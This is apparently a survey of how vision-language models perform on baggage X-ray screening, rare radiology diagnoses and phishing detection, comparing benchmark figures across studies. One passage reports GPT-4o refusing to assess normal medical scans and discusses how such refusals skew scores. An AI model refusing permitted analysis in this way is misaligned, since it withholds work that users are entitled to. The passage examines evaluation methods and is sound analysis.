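*Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares STING-BEE with general-purpose models on 1,594 questions about pairs of baggage scans, one from above and one from the side. STING-BEE answered 23.8% correctly, GPT-4o 47.0%, o3 49.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6% and Qwen3-VL-235B 58.8%. These general-purpose models seem to be the newest with published results on baggage scans, but newer models have since replaced them.

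STING-BEE was at a disadvantage on this test because it was trained on single views. Qwen3-VL-235B may have had an advantage because it generated the captions from which Peng and colleagues derived the questions. Most of the items are phones, laptops and bottles of liquid, so the test measures how well a model reads scans in general much more than how well it detects weapons.

Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 44,019 examples of their own. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 65.4%, above every general-purpose model in the study. Recognition of partly hidden objects improved by 23 points and counting by 18. Accuracy on questions about where two objects lie relative to each other rose by only six points, to 44%, which is below o3's score without such training. A second view raised the trained model's accuracy by 3.3 points, but it made little difference to three general models without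 this training and slightly lowered the accuracy of one.

### What OneFocus changes

In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute STING-BEE's weaknesses partly to its repetitive captions and short, fixed-format answers. On their own benchmark, 10.9% of STING-BEE's outputs were invalid, such as a lone full stop. Their dataset, MMXray, has 52,124 captioned scans, covers 28 categories in roughly equal numbers, and includes scans from airports, underground stations and parcel depots. People labelled the items and their attributes, a VLM turned the labels into varied captions, and people checked a large share of the results. The training conversations include multiple-choice and open questions.

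OneFocus builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model from early 2025. Wen and colleagues first trained its whole language model on captions, then used LoRA to train it on the conversations. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly before and after this training.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OneFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Which item is it? | 33.1% | 75.2% |
| How many are there? | 45.2% | 60.7% |
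| Where is it? | 63.2% | 76.5% |
| Does the item have this feature? | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Is this claim about the scan true? | 54.8% | 69.7% |
| General knowledge of X-ray screening, without an image | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 56.9% | 72.8% |

General knowledge barely improved, while identification improved by 42 points. So the original model's main weakness was recognising items in scans, rather than textbook knowledge of screening. STING-BEE averaged 47.8% on the same questions, nine points below the untrained Qwen model.

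Much of the gain depended on 3,000 synthetic scans with heavily overlapping items. Blending two scans directly would give the wrong brightness where objects overlap, so the software converts brightness to optical depth, adds the depths and converts the sum back. Without these scans in training, the average was 64.7% and identification reached only 55.4%. Overlap therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty, though the gain would be less impressive if the test also included synthetic scans.

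### Features and words

The unfamiliar look of a scan may defeat the image encoder itself, or only the link between its features and the right words.

Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues (2025), in *Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They studied detectors that find a named object by comparing the features of each image region with those of the name. Detectors trained on photographs do badly on X-ray scans. The researchers left the detectors unchanged but replaced each name's features with those of example images. They used real scans where they had them, and otherwise web photographs recoloured to match the object's likely material. The detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, rose by 8.4 points on average. Features learned from photographs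 must therefore still distinguish many objects in a scan, even where they no longer match the features of the objects' names.

Wen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from training different parts of a small Qwen model on captions. Training the language model with LoRA raised the overlap with the reference captions from 29.4 to 55.8. But training only the image encoder in the same way raised it to 54.9, a difference too small to show where the problem lies. A model can also improve on this measure just by learning the captions' usual phrasing.

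An encoder's features may be inadequate for faint details. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared two encoders on X-ray images of defects in metal castings. With both encoders frozen, the one whose features derived from web images scored 7.9, and the one trained on ImageNet, an older photograph collection, scored 21.3. Retraining everything raised the scores to 27.8 and 29.7, respectively. The study did not test baggage scans, but it shows that freezing the encoder can lower performance.

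### Missed items, invented items and clean bags

General-purpose models both miss and invent items in scans, and which error is more common depends on the question. Wen and colleagues asked models to answer yes or no to claims about the type, number or features of items in a scan. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only 50.1% of the true claims and 29.1% of the false ones, while OneFocus accepted 70.4% and 29.2%. Training therefore reduced wrong denials but not wrong acceptances, and raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.55 to 1.1.

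Wen and colleagues describe a strong bias towards answering "no" in most VLMs. InternVL3.5-8B showed this bias too. The much older LLaVA 1.5 did not, and it performed about as well as OneFocus on these claims.

Velayudhan and colleagues asked more suggestive questions, such as where the cutter is in a scan that contains no cutter. The sample question has three options, including that there is none. GPT-4o answered 25.2% of these questions correctly, Llama 3.2 11.6% and STING-BEE 27.8%, all below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The models evidently tended to accept that the item was there and choose a location for it. Training on scans reduced this error only slightly.

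Nearly all bags at an airport are harmless, so a detector's usefulness depends largely on its false-alarm rate on clean bags. None of the four VLM studies reports that rate. Only 949 of the STCray scans, about 2%, contain no threat, and 349 of those are in the test set. Wen and colleagues collected images of clean bags but used them as backgrounds for their synthetic scans. Existing data would allow a proper test, since SIXray alone has more than a million scans without a listed item and fewer than 9,000 with one.

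When a bag contains a wrench or pliers, confusing the two matters little in practice because either would lead to a search, as Velayudhan and colleagues point out. But in a clean bag, every category adds a chance of a false alarm, as every time window does in video monitoring. With 20 types of item and an independent 1% false-alarm rate for each, 18% of clean bags would be searched.

### A threat in several parts

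Objects that are harmless alone can also make a bag dangerous in combination. *Falcon* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect such combinations. Its dataset includes about 7,000 scans of bags with inert samples of three types of component. Edited copies, from which software removed one or more components, bring the total to about 50,000 images.

The Falcon model first outlines possible components. It then estimates which types are present, whether they could belong together and how risky the scan is overall. The language model receives these estimates as seven extra tokens before it answers.

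Without training on this collection, general-purpose models correctly judged whether a component was present 56 to 58% of the time. STING-BEE had an accuracy of 57.14% and an F1 of 36.36%. A model that always answers "present" would get exactly this accuracy and macro-F1 if all seven possible combinations of components were equally common. Two of the general-purpose models had almost identical scores, so they too probably reported components that weren't there and couldn't tell whether one was present.

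Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of STING-BEE, Falcon and the general-purpose model Groma to 98%. Most of the remaining errors were about how the components relate.

| Error | STING-BEE | Groma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a component | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Mentions a component or relation that the scan does not support | 6.4% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Misjudges whether components belong together | 36.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
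| Gives a risk that contradicts its other findings | 31.5% | 25.4% | 5.9% |

Falcon's advantage in the third row comes partly from its training. Michael and colleagues set a compatibility value for each pair of component types and then trained Falcon directly on those values, so it could score well by learning them.

Perception was still the larger obstacle when Falcon had to outline every component that could belong to a device. Its outlines scored 50.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. Supplying the correct choice of regions raised the score to 59.6, and supplying correct outlines raised it to 79.5. Replacing Falcon's language model with the much newer Qwen3.5-VL added less than one point, so a better general language model did little to make up for weak perception.

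Like the other studies, this one gives no false-alarm rate for clean bags. The test seems to include no clean bags, since the editing produced scans with one, two or three types of component.

### New scanners and unseen items

Scanners differ in viewing geometry, resolution and the colours they assign to materials, as Gaus, Bhowmik and Akcay describe in their work on moving detectors from one scanner to another. *CRaFT-XDet* (November 2026), which covers a conventional detector, still calls reliable performance across scanners a critical challenge.

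VLMs transfer to new X-ray datasets better than conventional detectors do, but they still miss most items. Velayudhan and colleagues trained four conventional detectors on STCray and tested them on SIXray and PIDray. The detectors located between 4.5 and 8.6% of the items, while STING-BEE, a VLM, located 21.5%.

Wen and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, training on MMXray and testing on STCray. OneFocus answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, against 32.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. STING-BEE scored 42.4% when trained on MMXray and 52.8% when trained on STCray itself, so unfamiliar scans cost it about ten points. (The 52.8% matches the score that Velayudhan and colleagues published for a question set that also covers SIXray and PIDray, so the comparison may not be exact.)

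Classification carried over less well. OneFocus raised F1 over Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 19.9 points on MMXray, but by only 6.9 on PIDray and 8.6 on OPIXray, a collection of scans of cutting tools. Its F1 stayed below 30% on both PIDray and OPIXray.

Items that were missing from the training data are also still difficult to detect. Peng and colleagues tested their model on three such items in another collection, and its average precision was 50.5 for wrenches, 24.2 for scissors and 10.1 for pliers. These scores are higher than those of an earlier detector designed for new categories, but they are far too low for unattended screening.

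The scanner is probably not always the main obstacle. Michael and colleagues used the same model of scanner as Velayudhan and colleagues, yet Falcon's outlines of named items scored only 16.6 on STCray, compared with 20.5 on PIDray, which comes from different machines. Unfamiliar items and packing may have mattered more than the machine, or the STCray scans may be harder. None of the four VLM studies sent the same packed bags through two different scanners, which would have separated these effects.

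## Rare and difficult diagnoses in medical images

A radiologist has to choose among thousands of diagnoses, many of which come up only a few times in a career, whereas a baggage screener looks for a few dozen kinds of object. A model can therefore fail on a scan because its training data included very few examples of the disease.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 cases chosen for their difficulty: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case has one correct diagnosis, which a reader can work out from a single image without the patient's history. A partly correct answer earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. Of the five models tested in August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1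 (1%).

Because the test had only 50 cases, GPT-5's true accuracy on this kind of case could be anywhere from 20 to 42%. This estimate doesn't apply to routine scans. In a separate test, high reasoning effort took six times as long as low effort but raised GPT-5's score only from 25% to 26%.

The prompt required the single most specific diagnosis and did not allow any statement of uncertainty. A model that recognised nothing still had to name a disease, so the test could not show whether it would otherwise have reported uncertainty.

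### Findings missed, invented and misread

Datta and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into types, with examples from GPT-5. The first type is perceptual error. One image showed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. That answer contains both a missed finding and an unsupported verdict. In another case, GPT-5 detected a cyst in the chest but missed that it was inside the heart.

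In an interpretive error, the model detects a real sign but draws the wrong conclusion from it. One patient had Joubert syndrome, a rare inherited malformation of the brainstem and cerebellum. GPT-5 identified part of the brainstem as abnormal but diagnosed a different disease of that region and stated that no further explanation was needed. Datta and colleagues call this premature closure, a term for the same error in doctors.

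In a third kind of error, the model's summary contradicts its own findings. GPT-5 described signs of over-inflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. A doctor who read the description might have noticed the contradiction, but a system that stored only the verdict would have missed the abnormality.

The model also tended to mistake rare diseases for common ones. It diagnosed several unusual malformations of the chest's blood vessels as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Datta and colleagues suspect that public training data contain far more examples of these acute conditions. The model can therefore miss a rare disease even when it flags the scan as abnormal, and the patient may then get treatment for the wrong disease.

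Datta and colleagues consider missed findings especially common but give no counts for the error types. The written reasoning may also differ from what led to the diagnosis.

### How far the gap has moved

Three months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The gap between the best model and the radiologists shrank from 53 percentage points to 26. Gemini 3 Pro also correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had got wrong, locating the swollen appendix and ruling out similar conditions one by one.

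The second version of the test has 200 cases and covers 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro from summer 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Claude Fable 5 had the best main score of the models, with 758 of 2,000 possible points, compared with 988.7 for the radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists' accuracy.

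These points aren't comparable with the earlier percentages, because the new test also scores confidence. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. At full confidence, a correct answer gains ten points and a wrong one loses ten. This matches the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 50%. Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 110 right. It scores 1,100 − 900 = 200 points. If it had answered "I don't know" in 60 of the 90 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,100 − 300 = 800 points with the same number of correct diagnoses.

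Much of the remaining gap on this test therefore seems to come from confident wrong answers. Open-weight models and models with medical training did especially badly, answering nearly every case, often wrongly. Medical training evidently did not enable models to identify which cases to leave to a radiologist.

### Rare in the training data

The number of examples a model has seen limits what it recognises. The best-known evidence is from 2024, when Udandarao and colleagues published *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often thousands of concepts occurred in five large collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those collections. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

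accuracy ≈ a + b × log(number of examples)

If each tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points, for instance, a concept with 100 examples would be 30 points behind one with 100,000. Collecting more data of the usual kind improves performance on a rare disease slowly, because most of the new examples show common diseases.

Most of these models match images with captions, while newer models generate answers and train on far more data. The pattern is still a plausible explanation for the errors on rare malformations, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can count how often Joubert syndrome appears in the training data of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

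### Rare diseases described in words

A disease can also be rare among patients, which is a related but different kind of rarity. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) measured how accuracy depends on it. The study used no images. The system had to name the disease from a list of standard terms for the patient's clinical findings, such as "seizures" or "short stature". The results therefore concern medical knowledge and reasoning, and a model that also had to find the signs in a scan would have another source of error.

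The study covered 2,000 patients and compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, with more common ones. The table shows how often the system ranked the correct disease first.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, with medical training | 46.9% | 7.6% |
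| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Retrieval method | 31.4% | 25.6% |

None of the eight small open-weight models in the study's main group exceeded 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about half its accuracy, while the retrieval method lost less than a fifth. The retrieval method compares the patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases, without generating text, and gives more weight to matches on unusual findings than on common ones. A rare disease with a good profile is as easy to look up as any other.

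The flat result needs a caveat, because some patient records and disease profiles come from the same publications. Jiang and colleagues removed findings from a disease profile if their only source was the publication that described the patient. Under a stricter version of this control, the retrieval method's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was 5.2%, well below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The method's true accuracy on new patients probably lies between that figure and the flat result.

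Jiang and colleagues compared rare and less rare diseases that appear equally often in text, and the gap between them stayed about the same. This suggests that scarce training data are only part of the problem, but the comparison included too few matched pairs to rule out scarce data as the full explanation.

### One score for two decisions

If a hospital uses a weak model only on the cases where it is most confident, the model's overall accuracy still limits how accurate those answers can be. If a model is right on a fraction p of all cases and answers a fraction c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases is at most p/c (or 100%, if p/c is larger). Llama-3.1-8B is right on 46 of 1,000 ultra-rare cases. If it answers only the 100 it is most confident about, at most 46 of those answers can be right, even if the 100 include every case it diagnoses correctly.

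For systems accurate enough to pass this check, the hospital faces two decisions: whether to trust the disease at the top of the list, and whether the list contains the right disease at all. Systems often use the highest score for both. Jiang and colleagues explain why this works badly by splitting the score of disease d for patient x into two parts:

s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

Here b(x) is the part of the score shared by all the diseases on a patient's list, and r(d | x) is the part that differs between diseases. Suppose the two leading diseases score 50 and 49 for patient A, and 12 and 7 for patient B. The top score favours trusting A's diagnosis, even though the second disease scores only one point less. Subtracting the second score from the first removes b(x) and leaves margins of 1 for A and 5 for B, which favour trusting B's diagnosis instead.

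But the shared level of the scores may show that nothing on the list fits. Scores of 6 and 1 have the same margin as 12 and 7, yet the lower level could mean that the patient's disease is missing from the database. The margin leaves out the shared level, and the top score combines it with everything else that affects that score.

The measurements support the distinction. Among the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the highest top scores, the retrieval method's diagnosis was right 45.8% of the time. Selecting cases by margin instead raised this to 81.0%. Subtracting an estimate of the shared level from the top score gave 80.3%, so the shared level seems to have caused the low accuracy.

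The patient data always included the correct disease, so Jiang and colleagues had to use other data to test whether the scores could show that a correct answer was missing. They used a search system that finds scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, and hid some of the relevant abstracts. The margin was better than the top score at predicting whether the first result was relevant, but worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained. Nobody has yet confirmed the second finding for diagnosis.

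The margin did not mark a diagnosis as trustworthy for any of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although the retrieval method was right for 19.4% of them. Patients at their first appointment, who have little in their records, would therefore benefit least from such a system.

### Few training examples and a good ranking

Training on scans with matching reports can help with rare findings. Shi, Cao and colleagues (2026) built CT-DiagVLM from chest CT scans of 20,000 patients in *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography*. The model matches images with text but does not write answers. Earlier models of this type learned to match a whole organ with its description, so emphysema and a nodule in the same lung both counted as "abnormal". CT-DiagVLM uses a separate learned query for each disease to pick out the relevant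 words in the report. Training then makes the scan's features more similar to descriptions of that disease and less similar to descriptions of others.

The model diagnoses a new scan by comparing the organ's features with an average description of each disease. Each description draws on hundreds of real reports where enough exist. The table shows six of the 60 findings in the largest test. A language model extracted the training labels from the reports, and doctors checked the test labels.

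| Finding | Positive training cases | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent in the aorta | 82 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 127 | 0.942 | 92.9% | 11.1% |
| Lesion of the oesophagus | 130 | 0.811 | 75.0% | 13.0% |
| Honeycombing (severe lung scarring) | 186 | 0.910 | 75.0% | 17.7% |
| Aspiration (inhaled material) | 877 | 0.801 | 25.0% | 8.4% |
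| Lung nodule | 11,976 | 0.668 | 60.8% | 35.7% |

A finding can be rare in the training data and still easy to recognise. A metal stent stands out on CT, whereas a nodule may occupy a tiny part of a large scan, and almost 12,000 training examples did not make up for its small size. The results omit the five findings with the fewest training cases (18 to 55 each), so the model's performance on the rarest findings is unknown. Shi and colleagues credit the disease queries for the good results on rare findings, but they measured the queries' effect only on averages across all findings.

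AUROC measures only how well a model ranks scans, but a hospital also has to set a threshold. The model's AUROC was nearly the same for oesophageal lesions and aspiration, yet the model found 75% of one and 25% of the other.

Shi and colleagues say they chose the threshold that comes closest to perfect detection, but the aspiration result, 25% recall with 8.4% false positives, can't have come from that rule. A threshold closer to perfect detection must exist for aspiration, because otherwise the AUROC could be no higher than about 0.55.

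Even a good threshold can produce too many false alarms. Suppose 60 of 10,000 scans show a pneumothorax, roughly the share in the training set. At the published rates, the model would find 56 of them and also flag about 1,100 scans without one, a precision of about 5%. A radiologist might accept that precision for one dangerous condition that is quick to check, but probably not for 60 different findings at once. The 92.9% recall is also uncertain, since it matches 13 hits in 14 cases and may come from a sample that small.

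Across the 60 findings, average AUROC rose from 75.8% for a simpler version of the model to 85.6% for CT-DiagVLM. At the chosen thresholds, however, average recall fell from 72.0% to 65.5% as the false-positive rate fell from 26.0% to 11.2%. Simpler text prompts raised recall to 78.6% without retraining, but they also raised the false-positive rate to 24.5% and lowered AUROC. On scans from another collection, with 16 findings, AUROC was nine points lower than on the original collection.

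### Looking for anything abnormal

A model might also learn to detect abnormality in general before it names a disease. *MEDIC-AD* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) adds this ability to Lingshu, a medical VLM based on Qwen2.5-VL. Two learned tokens, "normal" and "abnormal", each give every image patch a score between 0 and 1. The model subtracts the normal score from the abnormal one to map suspicious areas, then strengthens or weakens its visual features accordingly. A small network condenses the result into anomaly tokens, which the language model receives along with the image and the question.

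The patch scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low, which matters for a healthy scan. The more usual method makes the scores sum to one, so some patch would have to stand out even if nothing was wrong.

In March 2026, Park and colleagues asked several models whether images from four sets showed any abnormality. MEDIC-AD had not been trained on any of these images. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

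| Model | Brain MRI | Head CT | Br35h (brain MRI) | COVID-19 X-rays | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 / 98.6 | 48.7 / 100 | 48.9 / 99.9 | 29.1 / 92.9 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 64.0 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 51.2 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 / 92.9 | 61.6 / 100 | 66.4 / 94.5 | 88.6 / 83.4 | 81.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 83.1 / 94.3 | 91.4 / 94.1 | 86.0 / 93.3 | 84.0 / 84.4 | 88.7 |
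| MEDIC-AD | 91.1 / 92.9 | 95.1 / 96.0 | 90.8 / 89.5 | 96.6 / 81.6 | 91.6 |

Lingshu is the fairest comparison because MEDIC-AD is Lingshu with added parts and training. MEDIC-AD had higher precision than Lingshu on all four sets but lower recall on three, so the main effect was fewer false alarms. A hospital that worries most about missed disease would gain less than the F1 implies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how MEDIC-AD compares with current general-purpose models.

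Training only the added parts also preserved Lingshu's existing knowledge. When Park and colleagues instead trained the whole model on the same data, its score on one text-only medical exam fell from 55.9% to 1.8%. Random guessing among the exam's four options would give 25%, so the fully trained model had probably stopped answering in the required format and may have retained more knowledge than its score suggests.

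MEDIC-AD can also draw a heatmap of the suspicious area. On brain tumour scans, the heatmap's overlap with the marked tumour was 87.6%, compared with 32.6% for Citrus-V, another medical VLM. However, the heatmap training used images from the same collections as this test. MEDIC-AD was also tested on describing changes in follow-up X-rays from 300 hospital patients. It beat Lingshu on all three measures, but its score on one of them, GREEN, was only 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1.

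### Refusals in the count

Some of the low precision in that comparison may come from refusals rather than misread images. Park and colleagues mention that GPT-4o sometimes replied to normal scans that it could not analyse medical images. They do not explain how they scored these replies, and that choice can greatly change the result.

In an invented example, a model is given 100 abnormal and 100 normal scans. It flags 95 of the abnormal scans and calls the other 5 normal. Of the normal scans, it calls 50 normal, flags 10 and refuses to judge 40. If the tester leaves out the refusals, precision is 95/105, or 90%, and accuracy is 91%. Counting every refusal as an error lowers the accuracy to 73%. If the scoring software treats any answer other than "normal" as an alarm, precision falls to 66%, and the model appears to flag half of the normal scans.

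A refusal is less harmful than an invented diagnosis if a doctor then reads the scan, so counting the two as equal errors is unfair to a cautious model. Leaving refusals out can make a model look better than it is. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned no answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those 90 were harder than average. Reasoning appeared to add 3.8 percentage points, but the gain was only 1.9 points on the cases that the model answered both with and without reasoning. Comparisons need to report the number of refusals separately for dangerous and harmless cases.

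### Better reasoning, slower gains in perception

General-purpose models have improved greatly on many medical benchmarks. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, using the same prompts for both. Neither model is current, but the comparison shows where performance changed between generations.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
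|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, reasoning questions with images | 40.7% | 70.0% |
| Mammograms (CBIS-DDSM), standard assessment category | 28.4% | 69.3% |
| Mammograms (EMBED), malignancy | 42.5% | 52.8% |
| Brain tumours on MRI | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions on radiology images | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Blood cells under the microscope | 80.0% | 75.2% |

The gain on MedXpertQA is large, but the questions include detailed case histories, and Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many of them without the images. Results are mixed where the answer depends more on the image. Florea and colleagues also cite a specialised model, Mammo-CLIP, with 82.3% accuracy on malignancy in EMBED, compared with 52.8% for GPT-5. The two tests followed different procedures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

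*ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate radiology software, separates perception from the rest of the work more clearly. When the agents were given the correct findings and only had to enter them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 on annotation tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, they scored 0.03 and 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 0.25. These spring 2026 models could use the software but could seldom find and mark the lesion.

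Specialised training doesn't guarantee that a model will perceive images better or hallucinate less. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, cites a study in which radiologists compared reports from several systems. The developer's earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, had a hallucination rate of 5.7%, compared with 10.8% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5. But two other systems built for radiology, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, did worse than Gemini 2.5, with rates of 19.3% and 53.8%.

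## Phishing pages and scam videos

A phishing page, unlike a rare disease, is deliberately designed to look like something common. It imitates an ordinary login page, often a bank's, so that visitors type in their passwords. An attacker can copy the real page's logo, colours and wording exactly, and the closer the copy, the harder it is to identify the page as phishing from its appearance.

An attacker imitating a bank's page can't copy its address, because the bank owns the domain. The decisive evidence is therefore the combination of the bank's logo and a domain the bank doesn't own. Neither is suspicious alone, since the logo also appears on the bank's own site and most unfamiliar domains belong to harmless businesses.

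Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the login pages showing a bank's logo are phishing pages. If 98% of the phishing pages and 99% of the genuine ones look flawless, a flawless look has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and leaves the probability of phishing at about 1%. A bank may run some services on another company's domain, so suppose also that the logo and domain don't match on 0.5% of the genuine pages, compared with 95% of the phishing pages. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 190 and raises the probability of phishing from 1% to 66%.

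A faithful copy still helps a detector by revealing which brand's domains to check. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) similarly argues that attackers can change a domain freely but have a strong reason to copy the brand's look.

### Naming the brand and judging the page

To use this relation, a model has to recognise the brand, know which domains the brand owns, compare those domains with the page's address and base its verdict on the result. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection*, measured brand recognition and verdicts separately. They collected 19,131 phishing pages from 2024 and the genuine sites of 243 brands. Six VLMs received each page's screenshot, address and simplified HTML code, and answered "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain". In another run with the same inputs, the models had to name the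 brand each phishing page imitated. The study dates from November 2025, and newer models have replaced all six. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Brand named correctly | Phishing pages flagged | Phishing pages called benign | Genuine sites flagged | Genuine sites called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.7 | 90.5 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
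| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.0 | 65.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 74.2 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 6.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 76.8 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 39.5 | 43.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 49.3 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 50.6 |

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny named the brand on 77% of the phishing pages but classified more than half of the phishing pages as benign. It also flagged 40% of the genuine sites, so its verdicts hardly distinguished the two kinds of page (d′ of about 0.2), and recognising the brand evidently did little to improve them.

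GPT-4.1 did far better, but its usefulness depends on what happens to the "uncertain" pages. If 1% of the pages were phishing, about 25% of the pages it flagged would actually be phishing, a rough estimate based on only seven false alarms. Flagging the "uncertain" pages too would raise recall to 99% but lower precision to about 4%.

The models' explanations suggest that appearance still influenced their verdicts. Ji and Kim sampled 100 of the phishing pages that GPT-4.1 had called benign and used Gemini to sort the model's stated reasons. All 100 explanations cited a lack of phishing signs, and 63 also cited signs of a trustworthy site, a category that includes consistent branding, which a good copy also has. In all seven false alarms, the model cited a request for personal data, which any genuine login page also makes.

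Screenshots were the best input for naming the brand. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 94% of the time from the screenshot alone and 30% from the address alone. Adding the address to the screenshot lowered Llama's accuracy from 89% to 63%, and about half of its failures with both inputs were refusals to answer. Ji and Kim conclude that addresses can add noise. This is true for naming the brand, but the phishing verdict depends partly on whether the address belongs to that brand. A system could avoid this noise by having the model name the brand from the screenshot alone, then using ordinary software to check the address against a list of the brand's domains.

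Phishpedia, an older detector, works in much this way. It finds the logo, matches it against a reference list and checks the domain. With a list extended to cover the test brands, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the genuine sites but caught only 43% of the phishing pages. In 96% of its misses, the logo's similarity to the reference fell below the threshold for a match, so the detector could not apply the domain check. It also performs poorly when the logo is missing. It flagged only 15.5% of the AI-written phishing pages in *PhishGen* (2026), most of which named the brand in words without reproducing its logo.

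### Suspicious signs and a benign verdict

Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection*, tried to improve verdicts by putting eight solved examples in the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced, in July 2025. One test page belonged to a small car-electronics business. GPT-4o listed a missing logo, an unfamiliar brand, an amateurish design and cluttered text, and wrote that the missing branding raised red flags, but answered "benign" with a confidence of 6.5 out of 10.

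Bhargude and colleagues do not state the true label, but they treat the site as legitimate, so the verdict was probably right. However, the listed evidence did not support it. The signs were also poor evidence of phishing, since many small businesses have clumsy websites and this page did not imitate anyone. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the same page as professional-looking.

Given only the address, GPT-4o called the site phishing because the domain didn't belong to a well-known brand. The full system lets a phishing verdict on the address override a benign verdict on the page, so it would have rejected the business.

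That strictness was deliberate, because an instruction to label doubtful addresses "phishing" had raised GPT-4o's accuracy on addresses from 81% to 91%. But the test set contained 289 phishing sites and 311 benign ones, so leaning towards "phishing" did little harm. In ordinary web traffic, where nearly all unfamiliar domains are harmless, it would do much more harm.

The reasoning in one of the solved examples even includes the unsupported claim that a fake Apple login page lacks the secure HTTPS protocol, although the address printed above it begins with "https".

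### Emails without a familiar script

Phishing emails to academics can be even harder to detect, because academics normally get messages from strangers about shared research interests. Zhou (2025), in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing*, used the language model Kimi K2 to write fraudulent emails to 1,000 invented scholars. One set followed four templates: a grant or award, an urgent request to collaborate, a peer review and a conference invitation. Another set had also passed automatic and human checks for coherence, plausibility and personal detail. A third had no fixed template. The models being tested received the scholar's background and judged whether each email was fraudulent. The test also included 200 attacks in the form of images. The table shows the percentage of attacks that five of the models missed in November 2025. All five now have successors.

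| Model | No template | Templates | Checked emails | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 70.3 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 24.1 | 15.6 | 24.4 |
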